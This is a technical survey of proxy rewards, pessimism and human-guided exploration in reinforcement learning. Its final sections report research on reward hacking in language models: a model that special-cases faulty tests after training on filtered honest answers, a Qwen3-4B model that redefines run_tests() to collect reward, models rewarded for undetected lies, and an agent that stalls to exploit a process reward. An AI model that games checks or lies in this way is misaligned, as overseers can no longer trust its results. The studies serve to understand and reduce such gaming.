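The same penalty is harmful when the proxy discouraged the best action. Suppose a state has two actions, and the agent tried the worse one, worth 0.5, 10,000 times and the better one, worth 1, only four times. With the same noise as before, an ordinary learner picks the better action 84% of the time, while a pessimistic learner picks it only 17% of the time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. In a two-policy system, the proxy helps determine which regions are poorly covered, so pessimism can increase the bias from weak coverage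 even though it reduces extrapolation error.

*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for both sides. The experiments first used data from agents pursuing the final policy's task, then added data from agents with other goals, including novelty in three of the four environments. Adding this data raised the average score from 46 to 60 with TD3 but lowered it from 90 to 71 with IQL. On the mixed data, TD3 slightly outscored IQL for a simulated walker. For a humanoid, TD3 scored below 4 with either dataset, while IQL scored 75 on the narrower data and 26 on the mixed data. Larger networks recovered much of the performance that the pessimistic methods had lost, so part of the apparent disadvantage of pessimism in these tests came from networks too small for such varied data.

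The amount of data also matters. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) cut ExORL datasets to 100,000 transitions and trained agents that can take on new tasks without further learning. Overestimation grew as the datasets became smaller and less diverse. Adding a CQL-style penalty improved performance on the reduced datasets and did not hurt it on the full ones. But Yarats and colleagues had found that TD3 outperformed the pessimistic methods even with 100,000 exploratory transitions. The comparison by Jeen and colleagues isolates the effect of pessimism better, because it adds a penalty to an otherwise similar method, whereas TD3 differs from CQL and the others in several ways.

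### Other ways to stop exploding values

The failure of TD3 in OOO may also depend on the network. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, traced exploding values to a feedback loop. When training raises the estimate for one action, it may also raise the estimate for the next action, which is part of the first estimate's target. Suppose an update raises the first estimate by 1 and the second by 1.2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the target rises by about 1.19, so the first estimate is now further below its target, and the next update is larger.

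Yue and colleagues found that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the value network, prevented this loop without forcing the policy to stay close to recorded actions, even with 1% of the usual data. The control by Mark and colleagues changed the algorithm rather than the network design, so it shows only that their version of TD3 failed, not that every method without pessimism would. Even when value estimates are stable, they can still be wrong for actions missing from the data.

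By 2025, researchers had more evidence that retraining could work without explicit pessimism. In the two-policy experiments with DreamerV3, Chen and colleagues trained new agents on an explorer's complete dataset. These agents generally did better than the original final policy, which had learned during data collection, and in some tasks they matched an agent that had explored for the task reward alone. Skilled play did not make up for reduced coverage, since new agents trained only on the later half of a task-driven agent's data, which contained its better play, did worse than those trained on all of it.

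Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, replaced pessimism with planning over many possible environments. They illustrate the idea with two slot machines and data from only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the first machine. Their agent trains on a range of models that fit the data, so it learns to try the second machine briefly and then settle on whichever is better. The agent loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains more if it is much better.

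NEUBAY controls overestimation without a penalty by predicting rewards over long sequences. Over $H$ predicted steps, an error in the final value estimate is scaled by $\gamma^H$ at the start. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that leaves 99% of the error after one step but under 8% after 256. NEUBAY cuts a sequence short when its models' predictions become too uncertain. On 33 datasets, it performed about as well overall as the leading pessimistic methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. It was strongest on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. In a two-policy system, this approach offers a way to recover actions that the explorer neglected, but the final policy has to keep exploring while it is in use, which may be unacceptable when mistakes have serious consequences.

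The newest work separates the amount of pessimism in a method from where it is applied. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied a two-jointed arm that has to reach a central point. They trained it with its shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart around a circle, and tested it in other positions. They prove, for an idealised network, that extreme pessimism can still leave the final policy optimal in new positions if it affects equivalent positions equally. Mild but uneven pessimism can do much worse. In their simulations, performance stayed close to optimal when evenly applied pessimism was ten times the maximum return, but fell as uneven pessimism increased.

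An offline learner is more pessimistic where it has less data. If a novelty bonus led the arm to practise more on one side of the circle, the final policy could become too cautious on the other side, although the task is the same on both. Weltevrede and colleagues got the best results by training the policy to act consistently across rotated versions of the same situation, which worked better than adding rotated copies to the dataset. This method requires the designer to know the symmetry beforehand, but it doesn't need new data from the explorer.

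## Human judgments used only to choose where to explore

People can also supply the proxy by watching an agent and judging its progress. Someone who can't program a reward function or demonstrate a task can often still tell whether a robot is getting closer to finishing it. But people make mistakes, get bored and disagree with each other, and an agent that treats their approval as its objective is also trained on their errors.

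### Feedback that changes only the choice of action

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) started from agents that learned only from a person's approval and disapproval. These agents learned quickly, but agents that learned from the task reward often overtook them later. Knox and Stone concluded that human feedback is flawed but carries more information than the task reward, which is correct by definition. They tested eight ways of combining the two. In each, a model $\hat H(s,a)$, already trained to predict how a person would rate an action, guided an agent that was learning the task.

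Their follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), compared the four most successful methods. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the feedback counts.

| Method | How the agent chooses actions | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Highest $Q$ | Task reward plus $\beta \hat H$ |
| Q augmentation | Highest $Q + \beta \hat H$ | Task reward, with $\beta \hat H$ added to the values in the update |
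| Action biasing | Highest $Q + \beta \hat H$ | Task reward only |
| Control sharing | The action $\hat H$ rates highest, with probability $\beta$; otherwise as usual | Task reward only |

Suppose going left has an estimated value of 3 and going right a value of 2, while $\hat H$ is −1 for left and 1 for right. Under action biasing with $\beta = 1$, the agent compares 3 − 1 = 2 for left with 2 + 1 = 3 for right, so it goes right. The reward it records for that step does not include the feedback.

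The agents had to drive a car up a steep hill by rocking it back and forth, and to balance a pole on a cart. Only action biasing and control sharing beat both the plain learner and the feedback model on both tasks, whether measured over the whole run or at its end. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task. Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it altered the learning update.

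The feedback could still affect what the agent learned. The learner was a version of SARSA, so until $\beta$ faded, it estimated values for the partly guided policy that collected the data. In the first study, $\beta$ fell by 2% after each episode, leaving 13% of its initial value after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500.

The agent's initial values mattered too. If they were too high, trying an action could only lower its value, so the actions people favoured, which the agent tried most, looked worse than those it had tried less. Nearly all eight methods worked better with low initial values.

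In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) treated human feedback as direct labels on the policy rather than turning it into a reward or a value. They found that their method coped well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback.

### Choosing a state to explore from

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, used human judgments to choose places instead of actions. In their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a person sees two states that the agent has reached and says which is closer to the goal. A network called the goal selector learns an estimated distance $f(s,g)$ from state $s$ to goal $g$. It models the probability that a person will call $s_1$ closer than $s_2$ as

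$$\frac{e^{-f(s_1,g)}}{e^{-f(s_1,g)} + e^{-f(s_2,g)}}.$$

The published formula omits the minus signs, which would give closer states larger distances and contradict the rest of the method.

Each round of training then works as follows:

1. The goal selector picks a state $b$, called a breadcrumb, from the set $\mathcal{D}$ of states the agent has reached, with probability

$$p(b \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(b,g)}}{\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}} e^{-\alpha f(s,g)}}.$$

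2. The policy tries to take the agent to the breadcrumb.
3. The agent moves at random for a fixed number of steps, which may take it somewhere new.
4. The policy trains on the stored trajectories, without using the human answers.
5. People occasionally compare more pairs of states, and the goal selector trains on their answers.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the agent relies on the estimated distances. If two states have estimated distances of 1 and 3, the agent is 7.4 times as likely to choose the nearer one at $\alpha = 1$, but only 1.2 times as likely at $\alpha = 0.1$.

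HuGE trains a single policy that travels to the breadcrumbs and is also the final policy. That policy therefore learns partly from its own behaviour, unlike the passive agents in the tandem experiments.

### Learning from goals reached by accident

The policy learns through hindsight relabelling. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to a red mark but pushes it into a corner instead. The attempt is still a successful example of how to reach the corner. As *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains, the agent's goal doesn't affect how the environment responds, so the same trajectory can be used to learn a different goal once the rewards are recomputed for that goal.

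A well-known version, hindsight experience replay, trains an off-policy algorithm on the recomputed rewards. HuGE instead builds on a method from Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. Their goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) treats every trajectory as a demonstration of how to reach the states it passed through. From each trajectory it takes examples of the form

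$$(s_t,\; a_t,\; g = s_{t+h},\; h),$$

meaning that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ led to $s_{t+h}$ after $h$ steps. The policy learns to imitate $a_t$ when it is in $s_t$ and has that goal. A trajectory of 50 steps provides 1,225 examples.

The true reward is 1 for reaching the current goal and 0 otherwise. Relabelling makes each example a success, so nobody has to judge it. The human answers determine which trajectories are collected, but they don't appear in the policy's training objective.

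### Simulated tasks, volunteers and robots

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks. Two were mazes, and the other four involved pushing a puck around walls, opening three parts of a kitchen in order, stacking three blocks, and building a small castle from four pieces (Bandu). A program answered the comparisons using a handwritten distance function for each task. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over four runs. Each task has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

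| Task | HuGE | Perfect goal selector | GCSL without guidance | Answers used as a reward | Distance function used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 0.4 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Puck | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 1.06 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 1.00 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

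HuGE did about as well as an agent with a perfect goal selector and far better than GCSL alone, which often stopped finding new places. It also beat, on every task, the agent that used the answers as a reward, but that agent also learned with PPO instead of by imitation, and its reward model did not depend on the goal. PPO also failed at stacking and Bandu when it maximised the distance function directly, so errors in the learned reward can't fully explain the gap.

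In Four Rooms, Torne and colleagues also tested an agent that returned to rarely visited states instead of promising ones. It eventually got close to the goal, ending 0.13 away on average, but only after exploring many irrelevant places.

In a test with real people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries compared kitchen states, mostly in sessions of about two minutes. Their 2,678 answers led to better learning than either the program's answers or 1,670 answers from four people. Torne and colleagues suggest that more varied feedback does no harm, although the larger group also gave 60% more answers.

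A real robot arm then learned from camera images to pick up and place socks, with about 130 human comparisons and 20 hours of training (30 according to the appendix), and to draw the letter U, with 150 comparisons and 6 hours. Both policies started from five imperfect demonstrations, which also trained the goal selector to treat later states in a demonstration as closer to the goal. The results show that the whole system can work on a real robot, but not how much the human comparisons contributed.

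HuGE needs the scene to be reset after each attempt. A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023), removed this requirement. In simulation, using comparisons to choose subgoals again worked better than using them as a reward.

### When the answers are wrong

Torne and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers in Four Rooms by adding random noise to the distances the program used to answer. The agent starts about 1.6 units from the goal, and a room is roughly 0.5 units wide. If the noise is independent for each state and has a standard deviation of 1, the program answers wrongly 36% of the time when one state is 0.5 units closer to the goal than another.

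At this noise level, the goal selector gave high scores to three separate places, only one of which was the goal. HuGE explored from all three and still learned to reach the goal. More noise slowed learning but did not lower the final success rate. An agent that maximised the same score could have settled at one of the wrong places. Torne and colleagues infer this from the shape of the score and do not report testing a reward-based agent at the same noise level.

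They also stopped training the goal selector before the agent had reached the last room. The agent still succeeded, though more slowly, because it kept exploring at random and occasionally tried to reach the final goal.

Random mistakes are easier to tolerate than consistent ones, because they partly cancel out when the goal selector learns from many answers. In Four Rooms, the start and the goal are on the same side of the map, but the only route between them goes through the two rooms on the other side. A person who judged by straight-line distance would consistently favour states against the wall that separates the start from the goal. Torne and colleagues did not test this kind of error.

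They argue that wrong answers can only slow exploration, since every state the agent has reached keeps some chance of selection. But that chance may be tiny. Suppose the agent has reached 1,000 states and can only progress from one of them, a doorway. If the selector wrongly judges the doorway to be 5 units further away than every other state, the agent picks it about once in 150,000 rounds at $\alpha = 1$, compared with once in 1,000 under a uniform choice. Random movement from neighbouring states might still take the agent through, but in a realistic amount of training it could fail to get through, just as if the doorway had been excluded from selection.

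### Whether the learned behaviour is unbiased

Torne and colleagues write that the policy learns "unbiased paths" to every goal the agent has visited, even if the exploration was biased. The labels are unbiased, since each trajectory is labeled with a goal it actually reached, but the policy's choice between paths to that goal may still be biased.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what this kind of imitation learns when it fits the data perfectly:

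$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, P(g \mid s, a).$$

Here $\mu(a \mid s)$ is how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, whatever its goal was at the time, and $P(g \mid s,a)$ is how likely it was to reach $g$ afterwards. The final policy therefore depends partly on which actions the agent took while exploring. If two corridors both always lead to the goal, and the human answers led the agent to take the longer one in 95 visits out of 100, the policy will choose the longer one 95% of the time.

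The true reward doesn't penalize the detour, because Ghosh and colleagues count a goal as reached if the agent is there at the end of the episode, however long its route. They prove that perfect imitation gives an optimal policy by this measure if actions have predictable results and the data-collecting policy gives every action some chance. Their proof also assumes that the policy is given the number of steps remaining, which HuGE's policy is not.

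If actions have random results, even the success rate can fall. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. Imitation takes the matching action only 60% of the time, because 40% of the arrivals at each goal came from the other action, so it succeeds only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. More data would not help, and a policy that started out optimal would fall to 52% after one round of training.

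The loss is small when the outcomes of actions are nearly predictable. If the 60% is raised to 99%, imitation succeeds 98% of the time. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that such methods are close to optimal in environments close enough to deterministic ones.

Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the problem to imitation pooling attempts at different goals, which does most harm when the goals require different actions in the same states. In HuGE, the human answers help decide which goals the agent attempts, so they also affect this mixture. The policy also doesn't learn from failure. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that relabelling a failed attempt as a success at another goal discards the evidence that its actions were unsuitable for the original one.

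If the agent got stuck while exploring and kept repeating the same actions, the policy could learn to get stuck there too. To prevent this, Torne and colleagues' method, HuGE, stops the agent travelling when it makes no progress and leaves redundant states out of the data. But the experiments measured whether the agent reached the goal, not which route it took, so they don't show how much the human answers affected its route.

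### Corrections in every second episode

A method that estimates values can compare actions instead of copying them in proportion to past use. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, combined human guidance with a learner of this type, double deep Q-learning. A person says how to improve an action, for example by turning further left, and a feedback model $\phi$ learns to predict these corrections. The model then adjusts the agent's proposed action repeatedly,

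$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k),$$

until the changes become small or it reaches a maximum number of steps. If the robot is heading 60 degrees too far to the right and each correction is 20 degrees, it takes three corrections to fix.

The feedback model guides every second episode until a set number of episodes have passed. In the other episodes, the policy acts alone so it can test its own estimates. The policy learns from both kinds of episode using only the task reward.

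Schiavi and colleagues tested this on a simplified billiards game and a simulated four-legged robot. The billiards agent received a reward of 1 for pocketing a ball, while the robot received 10 for reaching a goal and −10 for a collision. In most tests, a trained agent or a route planner supplied the labels.

| | Billiards | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Learned slowly | Ineffective |
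| Corrections | 500–1,000 labels cut training steps by about a third | 350–500 labels were enough |
| Approval or disapproval | Needed five times as many labels | Needed about ten times as many labels |
| Demonstrations | Similar or slightly worse with the same number of labels | 50–100 labels were enough |

Demonstrations probably did so well in navigation because heading straight for the goal usually works. A simple rule that guided the robot towards the goal gave similar results.

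In a final test, people gave 500 corrections in less than 40 minutes. Schiavi and colleagues used these corrections to train a navigation policy in simulation and put it on a real robot, which crossed several obstacle courses with few collisions.

The guidance could still leave some bias. In navigation, the learning targets covered several steps, so, as with DeDQN, the values could partly reflect actions the feedback model had chosen. This could not happen in billiards, where the discount factor was 0 and only the immediate result counted. Schiavi and colleagues did not measure whether the final policies kept any tendencies from the guidance, and they did not test deliberately wrong corrections during guided exploration.

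They also used feedback models to correct a policy's actions after training, so the feedback directly affected the robot's behaviour. With about 500 labels, this raised how often the robot passed obstacles on a user's preferred side from 48% to 96%. But in a building very different from the training environment, a feedback model that could change the robot's direction by up to 180 degrees lowered its success rate from 68% to 61% and raised its collision rate from 4% to 21%.

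## A language model trained only on correct answers

A language model can learn by imitation, much as the policy in HuGE does. It writes many answers, someone keeps the correct ones, and the model trains to reproduce them. But the model often writes out its reasoning before the answer, and checking the answer does not verify the reasoning.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles exploration with a proxy reward. While the model was generating its training data, a prompt pushed it to pass tests by any means, as a proxy reward might. The model then trained only on answers that met the true standard, an honest solution to the problem.

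### Honest answers to a dishonest prompt

When a model cheats on a task, the usual explanation is that its training mistakenly rewarded similar cheating. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner wanted to know whether a model could learn to cheat without such a mistake.

They used coding problems that came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. One problem asks for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and one of its tests gives 20 as the right result for 10, 20 and 0. A correct function returns 0 and fails. To pass, the code has to special-case the test, for example by returning 20 for exactly those inputs. The experiment had four steps:

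1. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, solved the problems under a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing them, and said it would get no reward otherwise. Another language model judged the answers and found special-casing in 28% of them.
2. For each problem, the researchers sampled ten answers and kept an honest one. They then filtered out any remaining special-casing and checked the data by hand, which left 146 examples.
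3. GPT-4o-mini trained to reproduce these examples, reasoning included, with the system prompt removed.
4. The researchers tested it on new problems from the same distribution.

The trained model special-cased significantly more often than the original, although none of its training examples did so. Three control runs varied the answers and the prompt:

| Answers used for training | System prompt during training | Effect on special-casing |
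|---|---|---|
| Honest | Removed | Rose |
| Honest | Kept | Fell |
| Special-cased | Kept | Slightly more than with honest answers and no prompt |
| Special-cased | Removed | Highest of all |

The first two rows differ only in the prompt, so the harm came from the model learning to produce honest answers, with their reasoning, in response to an ordinary request, not from the honest answers themselves.

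The comparison between the first and third rows is weaker evidence than it seems. One reader of the post pointed out that a model trained on special-cased answers with the prompt still in place may mostly learn to follow the prompt. That would make the model a poor benchmark for how much cheating can be learned from dishonest examples.

### Reasoning that passes the filter

The honest answers often contained reasoning about how to satisfy the tests. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model's reasoning identified the error in the test and raised the option of adding a condition to work around it, but the final function was correct. The filter kept this answer because the code was honest.

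Let $x$ be a problem, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the code. A model that imitated the selected answers perfectly would learn

$$\pi(c, y \mid x) \propto \mu(c, y \mid x)\; \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ is honest}\,],$$

where $\mu$ is the original model under the system prompt, and the last factor is 1 for honest code and 0 otherwise. HuGE's policy has the same form, with the data collector's habits multiplied by a measure of success. The filter changes how common a line of reasoning is only to the extent that it leads to dishonest code.

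Removing every dishonest answer can lower the share of answers that mention the tests only slightly. Suppose the prompted model mentions the tests in 60% of its answers, and special-cases in 40% of those and 10% of the others. It then special-cases in 28% of all its answers, as GPT-4o-mini did. Removing those answers lowers the share that mention the tests from 60% to 50%.

This explains the reasoning but not the cheating. A model that perfectly imitated correct answers would never special-case the tests, so the cheating must come from imperfect learning. One reader suggested that a small amount of training changes the model's reasoning more than its final choices, because its prior habits of reasoning on these problems are weaker. Its reasoning then turns to passing the tests, and its code tends to follow its reasoning.

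Suppose a model mentions the tests in 10% of its answers and special-cases in 50% of those, so it special-cases in 5% of all answers. After training, it mentions the tests in 50% of its answers, and the honest examples have reduced special-casing to 20% of those. The overall rate has doubled to 10%, even though the model now special-cases less often when it mentions the tests. If a model started by mentioning the tests in 90% of its answers and special-casing in 60% of those, the same training would reduce its overall rate from 54% to 10%.

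Results from other models fit this account. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained three larger or newer OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In all three models, the final rate was higher than after training with the prompt kept.

These tests were mainly a check for subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that show no visible sign of it. Subliminal learning works best when both models start from the same weights, so an effect in different models suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

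The bias here arises because each label judges only part of the text that the model learns to reproduce, even though the labels are correct and the examples cover the right problems. It differs from the four kinds that affect ordinary reinforcement learning through the choice of states.

### How far the result goes

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and 146 examples is a small number. They think this effect is "almost certainly not" why leading models cheat, since developers don't normally collect data under a prompt that encourages cheating. They worry that some other training procedure might also make a model reason more about cheating, and that better detection of cheating in its answers would not prevent the harm.

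One reader doubted the filter because a language model did most of the judging, and the manual check did catch two or three special-cased answers that the judge had missed. However, the researchers first saw the effect in the multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two pieces of code and no judge was needed, so mislabelled answers are unlikely to explain the whole result.

Another reader noted that the training and test conditions differed, even though the problems came from the same distribution, because the researchers removed special-cased answers only in training. This is true of any method that trains on selected answers. It also means that when the model's reasoning came close to special-casing, the only examples it had learned from were ones that decided against it.

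The most important missing control is training on the code alone, without the reasoning. If the reasoning is the source of the bias, this should remove most of the effect. Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test, and also predicted that halving the share of examples that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The figure is lower for GPT-4o-mini to allow for some subliminal learning.

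Readers also disagreed about what the training reinforces. Turner thinks the result supports the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so rewarding a good outcome can strengthen a bad way of reaching it. But training only makes the written reasoning more likely. As one reader replied, the network may learn to produce the same words through a different internal computation.

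Nobody has shown how long the bias would last. More training on the same examples might eventually reduce special-casing to zero, as the formula for a perfect imitator implies, and ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards might also remove it. How long it lasts matters for designs like Punjwani and Goldblum's, in which a second model imitates a novelty-seeking model's correct answers before practising on its own. If that practice corrects only the answers, the second model could keep the novelty-seeking model's habits of reasoning.

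### Tampering in answers that are correct

*Steering RL Training* found a weaker form of the same problem in reinforcement learning, without a prompt that encouraged cheating. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to solve programming problems from the website LeetCode. A loophole in the environment let the model define its own run_tests(), the function that checked its answers, and receive the reward whether or not its solution worked.

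The model was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers were wrong and passed only its own version of the check. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but also replaced the checking function.

Two remedies used a monitor with access to the correct tests, so it identified every wrong solution that exploited the loophole. One penalized those solutions. The other, called screening, excluded them from training, much as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had filtered out special-cased code. The rate of cheating stayed near zero with penalties but rose to 0.9% with screening, even though no successful cheat contributed to an update.

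Correct answers that replaced the checking function passed the screen and became more common, which made outright cheating more likely. Penalizing cheating answers works against this because it also discourages whatever else those answers contain, which screening does not do.

The increase was small, and a stricter monitor could have flagged the replaced function as well, since it appears in the code. Suspicious reasoning is harder to define. The remedies differed more when the monitors were less accurate. Cheating rose above 20% in four of the screened runs but only one of the penalised runs.

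### Reversing the prompts

If a prompt used only to collect data can leave a harmful bias in the final model, it might also leave a useful one. Two months after the first experiment, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz et al., 2025) tested this with the prompts reversed. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the reward function scores them as usual. The model then trains on those answers as if it had written them under a more permissive prompt.

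For example, the model answers the request "be honest to the user", then trains on that same answer with the request changed to "lie to the user". Training on an honest answer teaches the model to be honest even when the prompt invites lying, while training on a lie that the reward function failed to catch teaches it to lie only when asked.

This approach is meant for cases where the reward itself is flawed, so it reverses the usual two-policy design. The way the data is collected, rather than the reward, reflects what the designer actually wants.

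In one experiment, each request told the model that its response would be scored by a crude measure, such as the presence of certain keywords, and the training reward followed that measure. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each request from GPT-4.1-mini and trained it on the best. Compared with before training, the model exploited the measure more after ordinary training and less after recontextualization.

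Using the same prompt at both stages always increased the exploitation, even when the prompt discouraged it, so the improvement depended on the contrast between the prompts. A general invitation to overfit to the evaluation worked better than one describing the specific trick, which suggests that designers do not have to foresee every flaw in a reward.

In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received a higher reward for lying than for telling the truth if a detector missed the lie. The detector caught 70% of lies. With recontextualization, the model lied less than after ordinary training and scored higher on a corrected reward that gave nothing for lies.

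With a detector that caught 95% of lies, however, ordinary training worked better than recontextualization. It cut the rate of deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization, and achieved a corrected reward of 1.90 against 1.71. So when the reward is already good, changing the prompts can somewhat reduce performance.

Recontextualization also made the models slightly worse at following instructions in some tests. In the lying experiment, every training prompt asked the model to lie, but only about a quarter of its early answers were deceptive, so it may have learned that it can ignore instructions. The researchers also suspect that the benefit could fade in long training runs if the model comes to behave the same way under both prompts, though they had not seen this happen.

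### Process rewards that decide only what to sample

A process reward model scores the steps of an answer instead of its result. It is a natural proxy for long tasks whose result is known only at the end, but a model can learn to exploit it. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent learned to edit videos with a process reward added to its outcome reward at a fixed weight. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence without committing to a result, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room before finishing, compared with 0.3% with the outcome reward alone. Reducing the process reward's weight to zero during training mostly fixed the problem.

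Other methods keep the process score out of the reward from the start. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, use it to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. Their method, PATR, works as follows on software problems:

1. The model starts four attempts at a problem.
2. After every 13 turns, a process scorer rates each unfinished attempt from 0 to 1.
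3. The two most promising attempts each split into two continuations, both written by the current model.
4. Attempts that score more than 0.5 below the median, or repeat one action six times, stop early. The others carry on.
5. The model trains with GRPO on all the attempts, including those that stopped early. Each attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its outcome reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group.

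Li and colleagues tested PATR on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.2% of them after ordinary GRPO and 27.2% after PATR with a process reward model. A control that branched attempts at random reached 24.8%, so about half the gain came from branching. The rest could be chance, because it amounts to only 12 problems, with one attempt at each.

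The benefit of guidance was clearer in a small grid game, where the scorer could measure the distance to the goal. A model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded 75.8% of the time with PATR and 56.3% with random branching. With a larger model, the gap was only 1.6 percentage points. Few real tasks have such a reliable proxy.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that uneven sampling introduces some bias. They describe it as controlled and local but do not measure it. Splitting an attempt probably does little harm by itself. Because GRPO compares each outcome with the group average, a plan that succeeds no more often than the alternatives gains nothing on average from appearing twice as often.

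Stopping attempts early is riskier, because it lets the process score affect the outcome. Suppose one plan would succeed 60% of the time and another 40%, but the scorer gives the better plan low scores and stops half of those attempts, regardless of whether they would have succeeded. If the stopped attempts count as failures, the better plan's recorded success rate falls to 30%, and the model learns to choose the worse one. The wide margin for stopping makes this less likely. Leaving the stopped attempts out of training lowered the score on SWE-Bench Verified from 27.2% to 25.8%, so on average they were useful as examples of failure.

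Li and colleagues note that the process reward model may also favour actions with longer responses. PATR produced the shortest responses of any method in the grid game, but the scorer there was a simple distance measure, so this result doesn't show whether the process reward model favours length. For the software tests, Li and colleagues reported the number of turns but not the length of each response. Comparing response lengths after guided and random branching would directly test for this kind of leftover bias.

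Process scores can also be used to choose among finished answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of correct answers that contain bad reasoning, which Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner exposed. Its method, PROF, samples extra answers to each mathematics problem. It keeps the correct answers whose steps score highest and, in one version, the incorrect answers whose steps score lowest, with the two groups as equal in size as possible. GRPO then trains the model on those answers using only the outcome reward.

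To measure how much bad reasoning this filter removes, Ye and colleagues used the language model Claude to check 2,000 answers from a mathematics model. Claude flagged flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct answers. Discarding the half of the correct answers with the lowest process scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would remove about 50%. About 18% of the remaining correct answers were still flawed, and the filter also discarded about 44% of the sound ones.

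Ye and colleagues report that PROF improved both final accuracy and the quality of reasoning. With the same amount of compute, the gains were almost 2% larger than without the filter. PROF also depended less on a strong process reward model than did methods that add that model's score to the reward.

However, selecting correct answers by process score brings the proxy close to the training objective again. Suppose half of the correct answers to a problem are long and half are short, and the scorer gives the long ones higher scores. If the filter keeps only the long answers, the model is never rewarded for a short correct answer and learns to write long ones. Although the outcome rewards are all accurate, filtering the answers this way has much the same effect as rewarding length.
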